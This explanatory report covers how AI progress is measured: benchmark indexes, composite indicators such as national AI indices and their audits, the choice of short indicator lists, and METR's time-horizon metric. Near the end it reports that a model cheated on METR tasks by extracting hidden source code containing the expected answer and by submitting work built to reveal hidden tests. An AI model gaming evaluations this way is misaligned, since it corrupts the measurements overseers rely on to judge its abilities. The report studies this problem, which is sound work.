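The time needed to reach a given precision is therefore proportional to $\sigma^{2/3}$ and to $r^{-1/3}$. Increasing the noise eightfold makes the delay four times as long, which is close to the simulation results. Doubling the number of leading models shortens the delay by only 21%. The formula is a rough guide, because it also implies that larger accelerations are much quicker to detect, but in the simulations they were not.

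Adding benchmarks may help even less, because it reduces only the noise that comes from scores being imperfect measures of capability. Noise also comes from real differences in how far models lie above or below the trend, which Ho and colleagues put directly into their simulated models.

Suppose models scatter around the trend by 0.10 units, and a single benchmark measures capability with an independent error of 0.30. Increasing the number of benchmarks per model from nine to 36 reduces the total noise from 0.14 to 0.11 and the delay by about a seventh. If the benchmarks' errors are correlated, the gain is even smaller.

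On real data, the detector found a bend in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That 1.95-fold increase fell just short of the twofold threshold, so the detector raised no alarm. With the earlier data included, the increase was about 1.7-fold. Ho and colleagues note that METR's time horizons also seemed to speed up in 2024, with the doubling time falling from seven months to four. This agreement lends some support to a real change, but the two series largely cover the same models.

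The detector's 38% false-alarm rate is a reason for caution. If the simulations used the same twofold threshold, at least 38% of simulated histories with steady progress would have shown an increase of 1.95 or more. The bend also came several months before reasoning models appeared, so they can't fully explain it.

### The same ranking, a different rate

Zhu's price index, which tracks what AI services cost at a constant level of quality, shows how much the choice of benchmarks can affect a measured rate. Zhu related the logarithm of each model's posted price to its capability and to the month, so the month effects show how the price of a given capability changed. The capability scale combined 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, using a method similar to the ECI's. Ten of the benchmarks, called anchors, had enough results for both older and newer models to connect the two groups.

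Zhu then looked for signs of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include the test questions. On six anchors, models from different years got different results even when their estimated capability was the same. These anchors were MMLU, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, GPQA Diamond, the school mathematics test GSM8K and the science test ARC. Contamination could cause this pattern, but so could other differences between older and newer models.

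Without those six, the ranking of 496 models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.998), but the estimated fall in prices changed much more. The table gives the annual fall from January 2025 to July 2026 in log points, with the equivalent percentage in brackets, for three ways of handling uncertainty in the capability scores.

| Treatment of the capability scores | All ten anchors | Without the six | Difference (95% interval) |
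|---|---|---|---|
| Taken as exact | 0.89 (59%) | 0.38 (32%) | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |
| Corrected for measurement error | 0.75 (53%) | 0.35 (30%) | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Drawn at random from their plausible range | 0.51 (40%) | 0.34 (29%) | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |

Under the last treatment, which Zhu had chosen in advance, the difference could be zero. That treatment also weakens the estimated link between capability and price, which makes any shift harder to detect. Zhu does not claim to know which treatment is right.

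The rate changed because removing the anchors altered the distances between models. If the scores are treated as exact, a model one standard deviation more capable typically cost 2.7 times as much on the full scale, but only 1.6 times as much on the reduced one. On both scales, the models on sale improved by about 1.5 standard deviations while average posted prices barely changed. For about the same price, buyers were therefore getting models that would have cost roughly 4.5 times as much based on the full scale, or about twice as much based on the reduced one.

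A short list of benchmarks can replace a long one for ranking models if both rank them almost identically, though the order at the top may still differ. A correlation of 0.998 across 496 models allows a model's rank to differ between the lists by typically about nine places, enough to reshuffle the top ten. Agreement on ranks is also no evidence that the short list will give the same rate of progress. To check that, a tracker has to compare the rates calculated from both lists.

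Ho and colleagues checked their estimated rate of progress by dropping benchmarks at random, which may not be a hard enough test. Zhu's exclusion removed most of the benchmarks that connect older models to newer ones, and random omission will rarely do that.

Nobody knows how much prices really fell, so Zhu's result doesn't show that the smaller set is better. But it does mean that a short list needs to be checked for more than how well it predicts other scores. GPQA Diamond was the first choice on all four of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's lists, and it is also one of the six anchors Zhu flagged.

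## How can compute, spending and adoption data be added to an index?

The benchmark indexes described so far cover only how AI models do on tests. Some people who track AI progress want a single number that also reflects training compute, company spending, the share of firms using AI, and revenue. Putting every series on a common scale and averaging them is easy. Interpreting the result is harder, because the series belong to different stages of one process. Companies pay for chips and data centres and use them to train models. The models then do better on tests, and firms adopt and pay for them only after that.

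### Different timetables, revisions and breaks

The US Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks, companies report their spending every quarter, and benchmark scores appear whenever someone tests a new model. A monthly index has to fill the gaps. If the analyst repeats the last quarterly figure until the next one arrives, spending looks flat for two months and then jumps. Stock and Watson's method fills the gaps with values implied by the other series. This avoids the jump, but the filled months contain no new information about spending.

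Past figures may also be revised. Refitting a benchmark index can change old scores, and outsiders have to estimate training compute when developers don't publish it, so those estimates can change too.

A change in what a series measures can do more damage than either problem. In November 2025, for example, the Census Bureau switched to a wider question on AI use. The share of large firms answering yes rose from about 12% in September 2025 to 30% in February 2026 and 40% that October. After the change, the share rose by about 1.25 percentage points a month. At that pace, it would have risen about six points between September and February, so the new wording would account for about 12 points of the 18-point increase. This split is rough, because adoption may have been growing at a different rate before the change.

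Suppose an index gives adoption a weight of one third and scores it from 0 (12% of firms) to 100 (40% of firms). A 12-percentage-point rise in measured adoption would then raise the adoption score by 43 points and the whole index by 14, even if firms had not changed how they used AI.

Statisticians prefer to join two versions of a series through an overlap, a period in which they have both. If 14% of firms had answered yes to the old question and 26% to the new one in the same month, an analyst could add 12 points to every old reading or multiply each by 1.86. An old reading of 7% would become 19% by the first method and 13% by the second, so the analyst would still have to choose between them. Without an overlap, it is safer to treat the versions as two series and use only the changes within each.

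### Choosing a concept and a scale

The standard guide to building such indexes is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). It sets out ten steps: define the concept, select the data, fill gaps, study the correlations, normalise, weight and aggregate, test sensitivity, break the result down into its parts, compare it with other measures, and present it.

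The first step is to decide what the index measures, because that determines whether compute and revenue belong in it together. The OECD says indexes too often mix inputs and outputs. An index of innovation performance, for example, should count new products and leave out research spending, or divide the products by the spending. By the same reasoning, spending doesn't belong in an index of AI capability, though it can belong in an index of AI activity.

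Normalising puts series with different units on one scale. The common min-max method sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 100. The next table applies it to an invented series in which training compute quadruples every year.

| Year | Compute | Min-max score | Min-max score after taking logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 50 |
| 3 | 64 | 25 | 75 |
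| 4 | 256 | 100 | 100 |

The same data look like a sudden explosion in the third column and steady growth in the fourth. An earlier index, the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, takes logarithms of its telephone and electricity figures because extra connections matter less in countries that already have many.

Min-max scoring also lowers earlier years' scores when a series reaches a new high. In year 5, compute would reach 1,024 and score 100, and year 4's score would fall from 100 to 25 without logarithms, or to 80 with them. A tracker can avoid this by fixing both ends of the scale in advance and letting later scores exceed 100.

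### Weights as exchange rates

The weights in an average determine how much of one series makes up for a shortfall in another, though people usually think of them as measures of importance. As noted earlier, the share of all US firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in less than a year, and quarterly capital spending by four large technology companies rose from $113 billion to $207 billion over a year. If an analyst scores both series from 0 to 100 over those ranges and weights them equally, one percentage point of adoption offsets about $13 billion of quarterly spending, a trade-off the analyst is unlikely to have chosen deliberately.

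The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements", whatever method produces them, and that includes equal weights. Experts can instead divide a fixed number of points among the indicators, but this becomes mentally taxing with more than about 10 or 12 indicators. Principal component analysis favours series that move together, so in a mixed AI index it could give adoption a low weight simply because adoption lags behind capability.

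Two highly correlated indicators can still measure different things. In an index of firms' readiness for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. An analyst could halve their weights as near-duplicates, or keep both at full weight because using the internet and running a website are different stages of adoption. The same choice arises with AI spending and training compute, and an analyst can't make it from the statistics alone without deciding what the index is for.

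### Arithmetic and geometric means

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by their number. The geometric mean multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root, so one very low score pulls the result down much further than it would with the arithmetic mean. Suppose two countries have the following scores for compute, capability and adoption.

| Country | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
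|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Country A leads on the arithmetic mean and country B on the geometric mean. Which mean to use depends on whether strength in compute and capability can make up for almost no adoption. The choice also affects how much a country's score rises when it improves. If country A raises adoption from 0.1 to 0.2, its arithmetic mean rises by 0.03 and its geometric mean by 0.11.

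In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) proposes an index that combines ten measures of AI systems, including planning, memory and economic throughput. It uses a weighted geometric mean to penalise systems that are strong on only a few measures. So far he has illustrated the index with synthetic experiments.

The choice of mean matters more often when scores are uneven. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which ranks countries by their preparedness for the possibility of sentient AI, compared both means. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.982, and countries moved by 1.13 places on average. Italy moved the most, from 24th to 29th, because it scored 55 for its research environment but only 5 for the readiness of its professions.

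A single zero also makes the whole score zero under a geometric mean. One remedy is to add 50 to every score before taking the mean, then subtract 50 from the result. On a scale of 0 to 100, this raises country A's score from 43 to about 56, much closer to country B's 60. The choice of 50 is also arbitrary, and a larger number would bring the result closer to the arithmetic mean.

### National AI indices

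Most working indexes that combine different kinds of data compare countries. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes Stanford's index and compares it with several others, including the International Monetary Fund's index of preparedness for AI adoption. The more recent *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) covers how countries govern AI.

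| Index | Subject | Indicators | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool (Stanford) | AI activity and impact | 42 | 36 |
| AI Preparedness Index (IMF) | Preparedness for AI adoption | 29 | 174 |
| Government AI Readiness Index (Oxford Insights) | AI in public services | 39 | 193 |
| Global AI Index (Tortoise Media) | Implementation, innovation and investment | 122 | 83 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | Governance and human rights | 38 | 135 |

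The first four rows date from 2024. The indexes differ in their number of indicators partly because some count a total and its per-person version separately.

Stanford's tool sorts its 42 indicators into eight groups. Thirteen cover research and development, such as patents and notable AI models, and ten cover the economy, such as private investment and job postings. Another six count conference papers on responsible AI. The rest cover infrastructure (including supercomputers and chip exports), policy, public opinion, education and diversity. The index combines inputs with results, which fits its stated aim of measuring activity, development and impact together. It omits the share of businesses using AI because Fattorini and colleagues found that the surveys covered too few countries.

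Four senior members of the team each gave every group and indicator a weight from 0 to 10, and the index uses the medians. They considered education and responsible AI important but gave them lower weights because the data covered some countries poorly. This is a sensible precaution against bad data, but it means the weights partly reflect what is easy to measure, a bias the OECD also warns about.

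In the 2023 ranking, the United States scored 70.06 and China 40.17, while the United Kingdom in third place and Singapore in tenth were only nine points apart. Extreme values contribute to this pattern. Private AI investment clearly separates the United States from the other countries but hardly distinguishes among them. It was $67.22 billion in the United States and $7.76 billion in China, which came second. If the lowest country was near zero, China's min-max score for investment was about 12, and the other 34 countries scored lower.

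Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the weights can significantly change the ranks of countries in the middle and lower parts of the table. Users can set their own weights on the website. Dividing by population has an even larger effect. Luxembourg then leads with 46.84, and the United States falls to third with 27.29.

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, which extends the data through 2024 and uses fewer indicators. Its data still end well before the release of the models that now lead the benchmark indexes.

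A national index of this type is also a poor measure of AI progress over time. Its scale appears to run from the lowest country to the highest in each year, so if every country doubled its investment, patents and models, no score on those indicators would change.

### An audit of one index

Without sensitivity tests, an index's builders can choose the method that gives the result they want. The JRC's *COIN Tool* implements many of the handbook's recommendations, including these tests. Adeleke and colleagues report auditing their index with an adapted version of the tool.

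The index gives 60% of the weight to AI policy, 10% to the work of civil society groups and 30% to wider conditions such as the rule of law and cybersecurity. It splits each of these weights evenly across five subject areas, so each of the three policy indicators in labour and skills counts for 4% of the total, and each of the four in trust and safety counts for 3%. Governments that use AI systems considered unacceptably risky lose between 4% and 10% of their score.

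The audit compared 47 versions of the ranking, with different scales, weights and ways of combining the scores. Changing the scale while keeping arithmetic means had little effect on the ranking. Using equal weights changed it more. Using geometric means changed it the most, especially with equal weights, because many countries had zeros on some indicators.

Adeleke and colleagues publish a range of ranks for each country. Norway ranked first in every version used for these ranges. The United States ranked 27th (range 21st to 33rd), China 42nd (40th to 72nd) and South Africa 77th (48th to 79th). Among the linear versions, about a third of all countries moved by more than ten places.

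Even these ranges understate how much the method affects countries' ranks, because they leave out each country's highest and lowest ranks and the versions that use geometric means, the choice that moved countries the most. Adeleke and colleagues exclude the geometric versions to stay consistent with the index's own method, but that method was one of the choices they were testing.

Leaving out a single indicator evidently mattered much less than how the developers combined all 38. The most influential indicator was the share of electricity from low-carbon sources, and dropping it moved the 135 countries by a combined 34 places, or a quarter of a place each on average. The audit removed only one indicator at a time, so it doesn't show that ten indicators would have done as well.

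An audit can also miss problems if its test is too limited. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) tried 10,000 random sets of weights for an index of industries, in a test that covered five industries and changed no weight by more than five percentage points. Ranks moved by only 0.19 places on average. By comparison, replacing the responsible AI index's weights of 60%, 10% and 30% with equal ones changes the largest weight by 27 points.

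### Linking the series instead of averaging them

The alternative is to keep the series apart and estimate how one affects the next. Ho and colleagues did this for the first link, from training compute to capability:

$$C = k\ln F + b.$$

Here $C$ is a model's capability on the benchmark scale, $F$ is its training compute, and $k$ is the gain in capability when the logarithm of compute rises by one. The term $b$ reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. A model with a higher $b$ needs less compute to reach the same capability.

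Compute and algorithms have improved together, so a simple regression across all models could not tell them apart. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated $k$ within three families of Llama models from Meta. Models in the same family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was $k = 0.168$, which means that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units. They then calculated $b$ for the leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

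$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 (no gain) to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from $k$, since each family had only four models.

| Family | $k$ | Yearly rise in $b$ | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times (7 to 50) |

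A low $k$ raises the estimate in two ways. Compute explains less of the observed progress, so more of it is attributed to algorithms, and each unit of algorithmic progress is equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also assume that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale, which they didn't have the data to test.

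The equation splits progress into gains from algorithms and gains from training compute. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and algorithms account for about 0.30 of that on the central estimate. The other 0.25 would require training compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year.

A second equation could link capability to revenue after a lag of $L$ years:

$$\ln R_t = a + c\,C_{t-L} + u_t.$$

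Here $R_t$ is revenue in year $t$, $a$ and $c$ are constants to estimate, and $u_t$ covers everything else, such as prices and marketing. Ho and colleagues do not estimate this link, and the lag would be hard to estimate from the available data. If capability rises by a steady amount $g$ each year, then $C_{t-L}$ equals $C_t - gL$. A longer lag then changes only the constant $a$, so a lag of six months fits as well as a lag of three years. Researchers can estimate the lag only when progress speeds up or slows down and revenue follows. The same problem arises with spending and compute.

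Companies also use revenue to pay for more compute, so the end of the chain affects the beginning. A complete model would need a third equation for this feedback, and the two directions are hard to separate with short time series.

### What an average can hide

Suppose that a tracker scales compute, capability and revenue so that each normally rises by ten points a year, and gives them equal weights.

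| Type of year | Compute | Capability | Revenue | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Costly training, flat sales | +20 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Efficient training, strong sales | 0 | +10 | +20 | +10 |

The index rises by ten points in each case. In the second year, twice the usual increase in compute produced only the usual gain in capability, and customers paid no more than before. In the third, developers got the same gain without any increase in compute. An investor or regulator would want to know which of these happened, but couldn't tell from the average.

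According to the equation for capability, if algorithms stopped improving, a gain of 0.55 units would require 26 times as much compute as the year before, instead of 4.5 times. (The figure would be 16 with the highest value of $k$ in the table and 98 with the lowest.) If developers managed to pay for that, an index that included compute would rise faster than usual even though algorithmic progress had stopped. In the linked model, $b$ would stop rising, which would alert people tracking progress to the change.

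Differences in timing also make turning points harder to see. Suppose an index gives equal weight to spending, capability and revenue, each of which normally rises by 10 points a year. If spending stops growing first, capability a year later and revenue a year after that, the index rises by 10 points in the last normal year, then by 6.7, 3.3 and 0. Someone tracking spending separately would see it stop growing in the first year, while the index would show a gentle slowdown that could easily be noise.

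### When one number is still useful

These objections concern interpretation and matter less for prediction. Economists' panels mix orders, employment, prices and interest rates without regard for cause and effect, and factors extracted from them have often forecast well. A forecaster can judge such a mixture by its out-of-sample error, without a theory of what it measures, as long as the relations between the series hold. The OECD's handbook leaves out composite leading indicators, which track business cycles, because they depend on quite different statistical methods. An AI index built by following the handbook therefore can't be assumed to forecast well until someone tests its forecasts.

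A single index is also reasonable when its parts measure the same stage. Two surveys of firms' AI use and a count of paying business customers all measure adoption, so averaging them can reduce noise without mixing causes and effects. A tracker could build separate indexes for inputs, capability and use, and then watch how they relate. Stanford's tool already publishes three smaller indexes, but its innovation index combines research output with infrastructure, so it can't show how much research a country gets from its computers.

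One number may be enough for a broad comparison of countries if the ranking holds up in an audit. Norway's first place on responsible AI held up, but China's 42nd place depends heavily on the method.

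## How are small sets of AI indicators chosen, and how do they fail?

Most AI indicators haven't been tracked for long enough to select the few that matter statistically, so people who follow a short list choose it mainly by argument. They start from an idea of how AI might develop and ask what they would expect to see if it were right.

### Signs that separate a fast path from a slow one

In January 2025, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman wrote two scenarios for the path to AI that could replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. In the slow scenario, AI keeps getting better at well-defined problems with clear answers, but it has not drastically changed the world by 2035. In the fast one, AI could reach the 95% mark around the end of 2028. Newman listed publicly observable developments that would point to the fast scenario.

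An observation helps distinguish the fast scenario from the slow one only if it is more likely in one than in the other. If the two scenarios start out equally probable, an event with a 90% chance in the fast scenario and an 80% chance in the slow one raises the probability of the fast scenario only to 53%. An event with chances of 60% and 15% raises it to 80%. Higher scores on mathematics tests are weak evidence because Newman expected impressive results on them in both scenarios.

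| Sign of the fast scenario | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning improves on tasks without clear right answers | Behind coding and mathematics |
| AI does work that requires gathering context from many places | Partly |
| AI makes fewer silly mistakes and is harder to trick | No agreed measure |
| Many people use agents that work alone for hours or longer | Yes, at AI companies |
| People give AI longer and longer real tasks | Yes, at AI companies |
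| Adoption spreads beyond enthusiasts | Rising, but still a minority of firms |
| Larger models still bring broad gains | Unclear, as developers rarely publish sizes |
| Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically | Yes |
| A major breakthrough arrives about once a year | No agreed way to count |

Fitzgerald's spending figures and the Census Bureau's survey support the entries on data centres and adoption. The best figures on agents come from inside one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day.

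Progress on open-ended work is harder to find. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from its own work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

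Newman thought the most important question was probably how far AI speeds up AI research, but he doubted that anyone outside the leading companies could see the answer. He was nearly right, though four METR researchers did spend 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026. Their main figure, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), was that Anthropic's internal version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But outsiders can't check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

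### Expert maps and question trees

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed asking experts which capabilities depend on which others. The experts draw the capabilities as points and the dependencies as arrows. Cremer and Whittlestone call a capability with many arrows leading out of it a "canary", after the birds that warned miners of gas, because progress on it would make many others possible. If experts thought that long projects, learning on the job and personal assistance all required reliable memory, a tracker would watch memory closely instead of following the other three.

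The map can be wrong about what depends on what. People once thought a computer would need something like general reasoning to play excellent chess, but chess programs succeeded by searching huge numbers of positions. An AI system may reach a milestone by a route the experts did not draw, so that the canary gives a false alarm. It may also reach the outcome without passing the canary.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ranks candidate questions by how much their answers would change a forecast. To build its "conditional trees", the institute starts with a distant outcome and asks forecasters which earlier events would change their estimate of its probability. Suppose a forecaster gives the outcome a 30% chance and is considering three questions.

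| Question | Chance of "yes" | Forecast if "yes" | Forecast if "no" | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 54% | 14% | 19.2 points |
| B | 5% | 90% | 26.8% | 6.0 points |
| C | 90% | 32% | 12% | 3.6 points |

For question A, the average change is $0.4 \times 24 + 0.6 \times 16 = 19.2$ points. The forecasts after each answer must average to the original 30%, and they do, since $0.4 \times 54 + 0.6 \times 14 = 30$. A yes to question B would change the forecast greatly, but it is so unlikely that the question is worth less than a third as much as A.

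A question's value also depends on what the forecaster already knows. If a fourth question would always have the same answer as A, its average change is also 19.2 points but falls to zero once she has the answer to A. A simple list of the highest-scoring questions could therefore include ten versions of the same one. A tree avoids near-duplicates because its later questions are chosen separately for each earlier answer.

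The method can also identify questions whose answers would bring two people who disagree closer together. Its weakness is that every number in the calculation is someone's opinion. A forecaster who is wrong about what a "yes" would mean will choose the wrong questions, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the distant outcome is known.

### Anchors and valuable fields

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, anchors its forecasts on the time horizon, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue. These measure what models can do on tests, how much AI speeds up programmers, including those who build it, and what customers will pay. An error in one need not affect the others. For instance, training a model on test-like tasks may lengthen its time horizon without bringing in revenue.

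Coding uplift is the hardest of the three to measure. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated in informal polls and interviews that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The company's benchmark index was rising only 1.9 times as fast as before. People may overestimate their own gains, and faster work on some tasks doesn't speed up research in proportion if experiments still have to wait for computing power. A forecaster who used the employees' estimate to measure research progress would greatly overestimate it.

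Forecasts based on a few indicators can shift quickly when one of them changes. After METR's report on Anthropic, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote that an "intelligence explosion" now seemed likely in 2027 after all (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration in AI progress (cited in Naam, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*).

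Another approach is to choose fields by economic value. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors that profit most from the best models. Their benchmark covers 11 fields, including chip design, finance and biology, and they deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. If AI revenue were spread more evenly across the economy, the benchmark would miss fields that produce much of it.

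### The range in which a benchmark is informative

A benchmark can cover the right subject and still fail to separate the models of interest. Each benchmark can distinguish models only within a limited range of capability, which can be calculated using the ECI's formula.

If a score $p$ has a typical error of $s$, the resulting error in the model's estimated capability is about

$$\frac{s}{\alpha\, p(1-p)},$$

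where $\alpha$ is the benchmark's slope. The error is smallest at a score of 50% and about five times as large at 5% or 95%. The next table uses the slopes of ARC-AGI and WeirdML given earlier and assumes that scores on both have an error of five percentage points. It gives the range of capability, in ECI points, over which each benchmark alone is precise enough.

| Largest acceptable error | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) | WeirdML (slope 0.08) |
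|---|---|---|
| 2 ECI points | 17 points | Never precise enough |
| 3 ECI points | 22 points | 22 points |
| 5 ECI points | 28 points | 44 points |

At 14 ECI points a year, 17 points is about 15 months of progress, so a tracker who needs that precision from a single benchmark like ARC-AGI must replace it about 15 months after it becomes informative. WeirdML would last more than three years for a tracker who could accept an error of five points. A short list of benchmarks can cover a longer period if their difficulties are staggered, so that one becomes informative as another saturates.

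The best model still scores only 12% on GDPx, near the bottom of the range. An error of a given size in that score causes about 2.4 times as much uncertainty about capability as it would at 50%.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar et al., 2026) examined saturation in 60 benchmarks that major developers had used in their technical reports. Nearly half showed signs of saturation, and older benchmarks were more likely to show them. Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones, but keeping the questions private made no clear difference. This is surprising if the main threat is models memorising the answers, but makes more sense if models mostly improve by training on similar tasks.

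### What audits find

A benchmark can also stop being informative because its questions are wrong. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems that people had already checked once. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark and The Decoder both report that at least 59.4% of those problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI has since graded the benchmark as flawed.

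That percentage means at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, were defective. A model with perfect programming skills might therefore score around 84%, unless it guessed what the faulty tests checked for or remembered the expected answers. Above that level, a higher score could reflect better memory instead of better programming. OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but it was also audited in 2026.

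METR's time-horizon tasks needed similar repairs. When METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, it removed 15 of the old tasks and changed the definition or human time of 53 others, together 40% of the original collection. Some tasks had confusing instructions or scoring errors, and others were easy to exploit. A small set of indicators is easier to check this thoroughly, but any fault the check misses also affects it more.

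### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best test of what happens when people rely on one indicator. To set each task's length, METR pays skilled people to attempt it, with bonuses for speed or success, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Under the original rules, described in *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, people failed if they gave up, gave a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours, while the models had no time limit.

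METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big).$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the time horizon. The formula differs from the ECI's only in that difficulty comes from the time people need instead of the pattern of models' scores.

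METR measures the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using models that were the best when they came out. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon has a constant doubling time.

METR's time-horizon indicator became famous for good reasons. Hours of human work mean more to most people than points on an index, and the scale has no ceiling at 100%. The trend line was also remarkably straight, and METR used it to forecast that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take people a month. In 2025, Marcus, a critic, noted in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the chart had spread from social media to the Financial Times. By March 2026, Thompson was arguing in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* that the measure had lost precision as it gained popularity. For instance, a 16-hour horizon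 describes success on a particular collection of software-related tasks, and does not mean that a model can do half of any office worker's two-day assignments.

The human times are less certain than the chart suggests. Of the 31 tasks in the 2026 collection that take eight hours or more, people had completed only five, and METR estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to see how much this uncertainty matters. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that scales every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

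The slope would be wrong if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, because they would have finished unusually fast and made the longest tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

### The longest tasks run out

Changing the tasks also changes the trend. The next table compares METR's estimates from the old and new task collections and adds the yearly growth that each doubling time implies.

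| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold / 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6-fold / 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold / 17-fold |

The first row hardly tests the change, because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models. In the last row, the two collections give very different estimates of a year's progress, even though they overlap heavily. Part of the difference arises because METR tested fewer models with the new collection, and METR found that new testing software had only a small effect. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and both changes made the trend line steeper.

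Even the larger collection was already nearly saturated by February, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing The Decoder, notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours. A model with an even chance on each of those five would solve four or more 19% of the time, and one or none just as often.

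Cheating is a worse problem. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it submitted intermediate work designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how the cheating was scored. Counting cheating runs as successes rather than failures raises the estimate.

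The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. With a doubling time of four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. No scoring method is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, but the run gives no evidence either way. METR also believes that cheating rates depend partly on the test's instructions, not only on the model.

The series had become almost impossible to interpret just when people who relied on this one indicator most wanted to know whether progress was speeding up. It also had gaps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR has limited staff and may measure a model late or skip it. Some people estimated the horizon from a composite index instead. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points double the horizon at an 80% success rate. Benjamin Todd, founder of the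 organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the best models could complete tasks 30 to 40 hours long. Such estimates assume that a relationship found at shorter horizons still holds, and they in effect replace the measurement with a composite index built from dozens of benchmarks.

METR itself has moved towards several smaller measures. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of rating conceptual arguments. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new results on these capabilities, which its full title also describes as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the new tasks include more open-ended ones and some that METR expects to take people far longer than those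 in the original collection. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, while performance on tasks that require judgement lagged behind.

### Is the trend exponential?

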